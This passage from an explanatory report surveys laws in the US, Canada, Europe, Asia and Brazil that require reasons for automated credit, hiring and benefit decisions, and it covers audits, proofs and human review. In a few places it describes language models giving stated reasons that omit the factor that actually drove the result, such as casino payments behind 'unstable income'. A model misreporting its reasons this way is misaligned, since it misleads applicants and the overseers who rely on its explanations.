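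Lenders also have some choice about which reasons are the "principal" ones. The CFPB sets no fixed number but thinks more than four are unlikely to help. To identify the principal reasons, a lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who narrowly passed, or with the average among all applicants. Any other method that gives substantially similar results is acceptable. The invented lender has only three factors and could list them all, so the comparison would affect only their order. A lender whose scorecard had twelve factors, as SCHUFA's does, could use the comparison to choose four to disclose and omit the other eight.

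Both comparisons assume that each factor has its own points. With most machine-learned models, the lender would need a method like SHAP to divide the result among the factors. It is hard to say when the outcome would be "substantially similar" to that of a points table, because no such table exists for these models.

If a computer scores a loan application and a loan officer then reviews it, the reasons for a refusal must come from the stage that the applicant failed. An applicant who passed the scoring but was refused by the officer should get the officer's reasons. If the score fell into a grey area and the officer then refused the application, the notice has to include reasons from both the scoring and the officer's review.

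### A second notice about the credit report

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) separately imposes a duty on anyone who acts against a person because of a credit report or a similar background report. This includes insurers and employers, as Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* points out. They must tell the person they used a report. If they used a credit score, they must also disclose it, along with up to four "key factors" that lowered it, in order of importance. They add a fifth if the number of credit inquiries was a key factor.

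These key factors explain the bureau's score, which may not be the reason for the refusal. Suppose high card balances lowered an applicant's score, but the lender refused because the applicant had started a new job the week before. The FCRA notice would mention the balances, but the ECOA notice would have to give the new job as a reason. The CFPB treats the two duties as distinct, so a lender can't satisfy ECOA by copying the key factors or disclosing that it looked at a credit report.

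American job applicants are entitled to less explanation than borrowers. The FCRA gives them the right to know that a background report counted against them, which helps if the report contains someone else's criminal record. But ECOA covers only credit, so an employer that rejects applicants using its own model and no background report doesn't have to give them reasons under either law.

### Two circulars on complex models

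In May 2022 the CFPB concluded that lenders could not use models too complicated for them to identify why they had refused credit, because ECOA applies to every credit decision regardless of the technology. A lender could not defend itself by saying that it did not understand its own methods. The Court of Justice took a similar view three years later in CK's case.

In a footnote to its 2022 circular, the CFPB described post-hoc explanations as approximations whose accuracy lenders must be able to check, and added that checking "may not be possible with less interpretable models". Read strictly, the footnote would rule out a model if nobody could check whether its SHAP reports identified the right reasons.

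The following year, CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) addressed the sample forms that many lenders use, which contain a checklist of common reasons. A lender may not tick the closest reason if it isn't the real one. If a model marks someone down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be enough, even if the lender believes that the profession predicts income. A lender that cuts someone's credit limit because of where they shop would probably have to name the type of shop or goods instead of writing "purchasing history".

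In a notice in the Federal Register (2025), the CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. It wrote that it wanted to issue guidance only where necessary and where this reduced the burden on companies, and that it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require. It did not argue that either circular was wrong. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but on its page for the 2023 circular it now states only that the content "has been archived".

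The withdrawal affects enforcement more than the law. Circulars never bound lenders, and the main statements in these two rest on ECOA, Regulation B and the commentary, which the notice did not change. State attorneys general and other federal agencies can still enforce ECOA, and applicants can still sue under it for damages. But a lender can now more easily dispute the details, for instance by arguing that "insufficient projected income" fairly describes what its model inferred from a profession. I don't expect that argument to succeed often, because the commentary still requires lenders to give the factors "actually considered or scored".

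### What a lender with a language model would have to state

Suppose a lender gives a language model a loan application and six months of bank statements. The model recommends refusal, giving "unstable income" as the reason, and the lender automatically refuses the loan. An analyst then edits the statements and reruns the model many times. Evening out the salary payments has almost no effect on the recommendation, but when the analyst removes three payments to an online casino, the model nearly always recommends approval.

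The notice would have to mention the gambling payments, because the model mainly relied on them. A lender that copies the model's stated reason, "unstable income", into the notice gives an inaccurate reason. "Spending habits" would be true but probably too vague. A notice stating that an AI system advised against the loan would be no better than one that cites internal standards. Pawar and colleagues found that language models often omit a fact that mattered more than one they named, so a lender that never tests for such omissions has little basis for certifying that the model's stated reasons are the principal ones.

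Regulation B classifies any method of evaluating credit applicants as "judgmental" unless it is a scoring system developed and validated statistically on applicants' records. A rented general-purpose language model would probably count as judgmental, but the commentary on judgmental methods refers to the factors reviewed "by the person making the decision", which fits awkwardly when no person made it. The stated reasons must still be accurate, so this gap shouldn't help the lender much.

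ECOA also doesn't require the lender to tell an applicant that it used a language model, which version it used or who developed it. Nor does the lender have to mention that the same file might have passed on a second run.

### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed the first broad American law on automated decisions in 2024. It would have required companies to take steps against algorithmic discrimination and tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision. The law never took effect. It was due to start on 30 June 2026, according to Scace (2026) in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. A presidential executive order had cited it as an example of excessive state regulation, and the AI company xAI challenged it in court. National Law Review reports that xAI and the state's attorney general jointly asked a federal court to pause enforcement, which it did on 27 April. In May the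 state replaced the law with a narrower one, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly), which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The new law covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It applies even if a human makes the final decision, as long as a system's output is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. Unlike the EU's AI Act, the law isn't limited to AI, so it should also cover a points formula written by a person and applied by a computer.

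The law does not cover tools that only summarise or organise information for a human reviewer. This exception is significant because a selective summary can change a decision without producing any score.

After an adverse decision, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to request more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the system used. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, says banks must show customers all the data behind a refusal. The duty to describe the system covers only the types, categories and sources of data, but people can request the data itself and have factual errors corrected, though not a score or a prediction.

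The list no longer includes the principal reasons. A company could describe a decision and the system's role in it by writing that software ranked the application 214th and the company then rejected it, without telling the applicant what lowered the ranking. The person who reviews a contested decision gets more information, because the law defines meaningful review as review by someone who has enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output". The company must therefore be able to identify those factors for its reviewer, but the statute does not expressly require it to share them with the applicant.

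The attorney general had to write the detailed rules by the end of 2026. The August draft offered two tests of whether a human's judgement is independent enough for the law not to apply, one easier for companies to meet than the other (Byte Back, 2026). According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the state has adopted final rules that extend to decisions about existing loans and debts and specify when a company may decline a request for human review.

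A lender in Colorado can satisfy both federal and state law with one letter, as long as it contains everything each requires. ECOA requires the principal reasons for refusing the loan, and Colorado's new law requires the system's role in the decision. Rejected job applicants can be sure of learning only the system's role. If they get no notice, they can't sue under the new law, because only the attorney general can enforce it.

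Colorado's legislators kept the duty to explain decisions but dropped the duties to prevent discrimination. This change is questionable because individual explanations rarely reveal discrimination against a group, and the law no longer requires companies to look for it.

### How much human involvement ends the duty?

California's privacy agency issued rules on automated decision-making technology under the state's consumer privacy act, and they become binding on companies on the same day as Colorado's law. The rules apply when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a human knows how to interpret the output, considers it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

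California also exempts some kinds of data altogether. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026) notes that Colorado's law covers several data sets that California's rules do not. These include much of the customer data that banks hold under federal financial privacy law, so many people refused loans in California will still depend on ECOA.

These triggers affect who can ask the employer with 1,000 applications for an explanation. Its language model eliminated 980 people whose CVs nobody read, and a recruiter read the other 20 CVs before rejecting 15 people. In California, the 980 could ask for an explanation, but the 15 probably couldn't. Colorado's law could cover all 995 rejected applicants if the model's ranking also affected how the recruiter judged the 20 CVs.

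The UK is closer to California. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the British version of the GDPR's Article 22. Companies may now make most decisions without meaningful human involvement if they provide safeguards, although stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The European Commission proposed a similar change for the EU in its Digital Omnibus. The UK safeguards require companies to give people "information about" the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. People can also still ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. British courts may consider the Court of Justice's ruling in CK's case, but it doesn't bind them, so they could accept a more general description.

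Quebec's Law 25 gives people the clearest right to reasons, but only for exclusively automated decisions. A company must tell people when it has made such a decision about them. If they ask, it must also disclose the personal information it used and "the reasons and the principal factors and parameters" that led to the decision. They can then put their case to an employee who is able to review the decision. A parallel provision covers public bodies. An employer in Montreal that let software reject 980 people would have to give individual reasons to any of them who asked, whereas one in Denver might need only to describe the ranking.

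### Explanations in Asia and Brazil

South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan screening. Article 34 requires companies to have a plan for explaining a system's final result, the main criteria behind it and an outline of its training data, but only as far as is technically feasible. A company could therefore argue that its model is too complicated to explain, an excuse that the Court of Justice and the CFPB both rejected. South Korea's privacy law gives individuals stronger protection. Article 37-2 lets them ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision, or refuse the decision if it seriously affects their rights or duties.

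Under Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, if an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights and interests, they can demand that the company explain it and can refuse a decision made only by automated means. The article doesn't define what the explanation must contain, so a bank might offer a general account of its scoring. A rejected customer would then have to persuade a regulator or a court that this was not enough.

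In Brazil, Article 20 of the general data protection law (LGPD) lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing, including those that define their credit profile. They can also request clear information about the criteria and procedures used. Companies may protect their trade secrets, but if a company withholds information for that reason, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. The law doesn't guarantee that a human will carry out the review, so a company could in principle use another program to do it.

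India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 contains no comparable right. People will be able to get a summary of their data and of how a company processes them, and to correct mistakes. A company must also make sure that data are complete and accurate if it is likely to use them for a decision that affects the person, but it doesn't have to explain the decision. India's Right to Information Act of 2005 does require public bodies to give affected people reasons for administrative decisions. Someone who loses a government benefit can therefore rely on that law, even though it doesn't mention algorithms. If a private lender rejects a loan application, the applicant has no general right to reasons.

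The table compares the main duties. Except in the American credit row, "automated" refers to each law's own definition.

| Law | Trigger | What the person can learn | Ways to challenge | Enforcement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US credit law (ECOA) | Refusal or worse terms, by human or computer | Specific principal reasons | No general right to a review | Regulators, states, private lawsuits | In force |
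| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Output materially influences a decision | System's role; more about the system and data on request | Data correction; human review if commercially reasonable | Attorney general | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| California, privacy rules | Technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision | On request: purpose, logic, output's use and the outcome | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions | Privacy agency, attorney general | Companies must comply from 1 January 2027 |
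| UK, 2025 Act | No meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision; logic on request | Comment, human intervention, contestation | Data protection regulator, courts | In force since February 2026 |
| Quebec, Law 25 | Exclusively automated decision | On request: data, reasons, main factors and parameters | Comments to someone able to review | Privacy regulator, courts | In force since September 2023 |
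| South Korea, AI Basic Act | High-impact AI | Result, main criteria and outline of training data, if feasible | Mainly through the privacy law | Government orders and fines | In force since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year for fines |
| China, privacy law | Automated decision with a major effect | An explanation, with no set content | Refusal of a purely automated decision | Regulators, courts | In force since November 2021 |
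| Brazil, LGPD | Solely automated decision | On request: criteria and procedures | Review, not necessarily by a human | Data protection authority, courts | In force since September 2020 |
| India, 2023 Act | No specific trigger | Summary of data and processing | Data correction | Data Protection Board | Individual rights due to start in May 2027 |

### Data, reasons and role

None of these laws requires a company to give the affected person its source code or trace how a result passed through a neural network. The closest wording is "logic" in California and "parameters" in Quebec. In Quebec's law, "parameters" follows "reasons" and "principal factors", so it more plausibly means things like a cutoff or the weight of a criterion than the numbers a model learns in training, which engineers also call parameters. A language model may have hundreds of billions of those numbers, and nobody could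 use a list of them to contest a rejection. California's rules let a company include the parameters in its account of the logic but don't require it.

Laws outside the EU require companies to explain some mixture of the data used, the reasons for the decision and the system's role. A company can usually describe the data and the role truthfully without understanding the model, because it knows which documents it sent, which score came back and who acted on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act and Colorado's law both start with the system's role, so companies that use language models may find these duties fairly easy to meet.

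Giving true reasons for a decision is harder than describing the system's role in it. A lender in Ohio or an insurer in Montreal doesn't have to publish how its model works, but it does have to know which factors led to the result. Those factors are easy to identify with a points table, but finding them with a language model takes repeated tests. The duty to give true reasons therefore limits which models a company can responsibly use, even though it never mentions models. A duty to describe only the system's role puts much less pressure on companies to choose a model that people can understand.

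Companies can meet most of these duties without justifying the factors they use. Under the American commentary, for example, a lender that refused a loan because of the age of the applicant's car must give "age of automobile" as the reason, even if the applicant can't see what the car has to do with repaying the loan.

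## Do audits, human review and appeals work where explanations fall short?

When a lender gives "age of automobile" as its reason for a refusal, the reason may well be true, but the applicant can't tell from it whether the lender turns down women more often than men or applied the same rule to everyone. Audits, cryptographic proofs, human reviewers and appeals can fill some of these gaps, but several have disappointed in practice, often for reasons that have little to do with technology.

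### Bias that no single letter contains

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, explain the usual measure of bias with an example. When 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, an automated tool lets 50 of the men and 40 of the women through to the next round. Dividing the women's selection rate by the men's gives the impact ratio:

0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8

Under a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, American regulators generally treat a hiring practice's results as evidence that it disadvantages a group if that group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group selected most often.

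Each of the 60 rejected women and 50 rejected men could receive a letter truthfully citing a lack of management experience, and none of the letters would reveal that fewer women got through. Kroll, Huey and colleagues point out in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that people who check their own results also won't deal with departures from the rule that favour them. *Accountable algorithms* (2016), a blog post about the same work, mentions credit applications that state the applicant's gender. The facts and result of a single application can't show whether the lender used gender, but running the system on a broad set of applications can help.

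An audit must cover enough people, though. In groups this small, a gap of ten points or more would appear by chance about one time in six even if the tool treated men and women alike. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, it would appear less than once in 100,000. A small employer may never learn much from its own figures. Finding a real gap also doesn't establish its cause, since the women may have had less of the experience the job requires.

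### New York City's Local Law 144

Citron and Pasquale wanted regulators to audit scores with full access to the code. New York City adopted a much weaker version in Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and covers employers that use certain automated tools to hire or promote people. Every year, an independent auditor must calculate the tool's selection rates and impact ratios by sex and race. The employer must publish a summary and tell candidates that it uses the tool, but the law doesn't forbid a low ratio.

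For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for employers' audits and notices in late 2023, spending up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined applicant might. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice. Among the 267 with openings in New York, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

The other employers may not have broken the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer judges this for itself, so two companies could use the same software and only one would have to audit it. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not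 the ones that don't.

Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad audit. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant sue under other discrimination laws. In a companion study, auditors said that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

Gerchick and colleagues later analysed 116 audits published up to November 2024. More than half included at least one ratio below 0.8, so employers didn't publish only flattering results. But many of the audits were poor evidence either way. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Suppose the earlier example had included 20 more people of unknown sex. If all 20 were women, the selection rate for women could be anywhere from

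40 / 120 = 33% to 60 / 120 = 50%

and the impact ratio anywhere from 0.67 to 1. On this extreme assumption, 70% of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might really have been below 0.8. When they assumed instead that the missing people resembled the rest, the share fell to 28%.

Some audits didn't involve real applicants. The law allows test data if an employer has too few records, and some auditors produced the scores with a random number generator, so those audits didn't measure how the tool behaved. Employers can also use data pooled from several companies with the same tool, and a job applicant often couldn't tell how many of the people in an audit had applied to that employer.

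The city did little to correct such faults. In December 2025, New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. They also made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of those calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer itself. (Their own firm conducts audits under the law.)

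The department accepted 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to research why so few people complained, or to set up a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. It also said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, but this is weak reassurance because it relied on complaints and most of the test calls were misrouted. The city's oversight of its own AI has a similar weakness. City & State (2026) reports that a separate state audit criticised the city for relying on its agencies to report which tools they use.

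An employer that uses a language model can also run a test that Local Law 144 doesn't require, changing a detail such as the applicant's name in hundreds of CVs and comparing the results, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. Missing data isn't a problem here, because the tester doesn't need to know any real applicant's race or sex. But if the model gave lower scores for employment gaps, and women had more of them, replacing a man's name with a woman's would not change the result. Only the selection rates would reveal the disadvantage, so a good audit needs both tests.

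The employer also has to repeat the tests when the supplier changes the model. Gerchick and colleagues had trouble interpreting differences between a tool's 2023 and 2024 figures because the auditors didn't report whether the tool had changed. With a language model, the instructions in the prompt can matter as much as the version, so auditors should record both.

### Proving that everyone faced the same rule

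An audit of overall results can't assure one applicant that the lender used its normal rule in her case. Kroll and colleagues describe how a lender could prove this without publishing the rule. The lender would first publish a cryptographic commitment, a short code computed from its scoring program. Nobody can work out the program from the code, but if a court later orders the lender to reveal the program, the court can use the code to check that it is the one the lender committed to.

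For each decision, the lender also publishes commitments to the applicant's data and to the result. It then adds a zero-knowledge proof, which shows mathematically that the committed program produces the committed result from the committed data, without disclosing anything else. If the lender uses the same commitment to its program in every case, it has applied the same rule to everyone. The lender can also prove some properties of the rule, such as that an applicant would have received the same score if their gender had been different.

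Kroll and colleagues apply this to the US Diversity Visa Lottery, which offers permanent residence to 50,000 people a year. Some applicants suspect that officials favour certain people, and programming errors led to wrong results in the 2012 lottery. Publishing the software wouldn't remove the suspicion. The software took its random numbers from the computer's operating system, so nobody could repeat the draw and get the same winners. Publishing the applications would invade applicants' privacy. Kroll and colleagues suggest that the State Department commit to its software in advance and base the draw on a random number it can't control, such as one chosen at a public ceremony. The department could then prove that the software and the applications produced the announced winners. It would be harder to prove that officials hadn't added fake applications.

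As Kroll and colleagues acknowledge, a consistently applied rule can still be a bad one. Colorado could have proved that it had applied each of its nine hundred incorrect rules to everyone. The invented lender could likewise prove that it awards 15 points for three years at an address, even if the applicant has really lived there for twelve. In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replied to Kroll and colleagues that technical tools alone can't prevent discrimination, because its causes often lie in society rather than in the code. For example, if employers used to pass women over for promotion, a rule that requires management experience will disadvantage women however consistently the program applies it.

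With language models, the main obstacle is the time needed to produce a proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that anyone can check a proof within seconds, but producing one takes close to 15 minutes for a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over a text. That time may be falling quickly, since the paper also lists one company's figure of 53 tokens (word fragments) per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a short recommendation would take seconds.

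Proofs would be especially useful to an employer that rents its model. The supplier could switch to a cheaper model, change its hidden instructions or cut its reasoning, and the employer might not notice. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes that suppliers commit to all three and then prove randomly chosen parts of the computation. Producing one such proof for a very small model took about seven and a half minutes. At the default settings, a supplier could still skip just under half of the computation without being caught.

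Song's method doesn't stop a supplier from trying several random starting points and keeping the answer it prefers. An employer could likewise rerun a CV whose score varies between 79 and 88 and keep the score it prefers. Kroll and colleagues' remedy for the visa lottery would help, provided that the supplier lets others fix the random number and can reproduce the result. In the meantime, employers can make their logs of prompts, model versions and runs more trustworthy by publishing a commitment to them each day, which would expose later edits and cost almost nothing.

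### Can a human reviewer catch the errors?

Governments mostly rely on human review instead. The European Union, China, the United States and the African Union are among those that have endorsed some right to have a human review important automated decisions, according to *The right to human decision*. Spatola (2026) reports in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a "human in the loop" is quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy on government AI.

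A human reviewer can discover that an automated decision relied on wrong information. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check flagged her by mistake. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

Huq nevertheless rejects a general right to a human decision. He considers whether such a right would make decisions more accurate overall, whether people need it to take part and hear reasons, whether machines fail to give reasoned and individual decisions, and whether automated decisions harm others. He concludes that none of these grounds justifies it. He also argues that the line between human and machine decisions is less clear than it seems, because people help build the systems. The dispute is therefore more about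 when people get involved than whether they do.

One of Huq's examples is Flint, Michigan, which used machine learning to find defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and let people choose where to look, and it found defective pipes far less often. This is a good example of how human decisions can be less accurate. But we can't learn much from it about the value of being heard, because the decisions weren't about people, who can object when their records are wrong.

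Huq would instead give people a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a score is well calibrated if, for example, about 10% of the borrowers given a 10% risk of default do default. Huq's right is also meant to address privacy, due process and discrimination. A refused borrower couldn't establish any of this from a single file, so the right would depend on audits.

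Green (2021) is even more sceptical about human reviewers. He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people are generally unable to do what these policies expect of them. He argues that the policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and software companies avoid responsibility. Many of Michigan's fraud findings were wrong even when staff took part, which partly supports his argument.

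Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it and to provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would also have to review and approve the plan. This is better than merely requiring a reviewer, because an agency can measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

Nevada's plan for unemployment benefits would be a good test of human review. Under the plan, as AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes it, generative AI would read hearing transcripts and evidence and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify a claim. A human referee would then review the recommendation and sign or revise it. The plan aimed to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes, which is hardly enough to read a long transcript, let alone look for something the model had overlooked. If the referee disagreed, the department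 would investigate the discrepancy, which could reveal faults in the tool but would also make signing the easier choice.

Before relying on these referees, Nevada could add 50 recommendations containing deliberate errors to their caseload. If they caught only 20, the state would know that their signatures offered little protection. It could also have some referees read the evidence and write down a decision before they see the model's recommendation. Doing this for every claim would use up most of the time the model saves, but a random sample would take far less time and still show how often the model and a careful person disagree. These checks matter particularly with language models, because a fluent set of reasons can make a wrong recommendation look well considered.

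### How often people appeal and win

Reviewers may have little reason to look for a mistake, but the person who lost a benefit or a job usually does. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue on due process grounds that Americans should have an individual right to contest AI decisions, in addition to rules for the systems themselves. They distinguish laws by whether they set out a precise procedure or leave it open, and by whether they also specify what result a person is entitled to. The GDPR's right to contest a decision leaves the procedure largely open, and doesn't specify who must hear the challenge or what would count as winning.

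Figures from American health insurance show that people rarely appeal, even when their chances are good. Private insurers in Medicare, the public programme for older and disabled people, often require patients to get approval before treatment. According to the health research organisation KFF, patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of refusals in 2023, and the insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the refusals that they reconsidered. That amounts to

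0.12 × 0.82 = 0.10

or roughly one in ten of all refusals. The figures don't separate automated decisions from human ones. They also don't mean that 82% of all refusals were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case. But nobody rechecked the 88% of insurance refusals that went unchallenged, so their error rate is unknown.

A low number of appeals is poor evidence that a system works well. People may not know a computer was involved, may not have received a reason they can dispute, or may be too ill or busy to appeal. Appeals also don't correct mistakes in people's favour, such as when Colorado's system gave food stamps to ineligible students.

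If a language model made the decision, the employer might be tempted to handle an appeal by running the model again. Take the application that a model rejected in 14 of 20 runs. If each run has a 30% chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one of three new runs will do so is

1 − 0.7³ = 66%

This would favour persistent applicants, qualified or not. A proper appeal needs a reviewer who can consider new evidence, decides before looking at the model's reasons, and has the authority to change the result.

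The employer's logs can let one successful appeal help other applicants. Suppose an applicant shows that the model didn't count her six years of leading a team because the prompt limited it to jobs with "manager" in the title. The employer can then use the logs to find everyone it rejected under the same prompt and reconsider them even if they never appealed.
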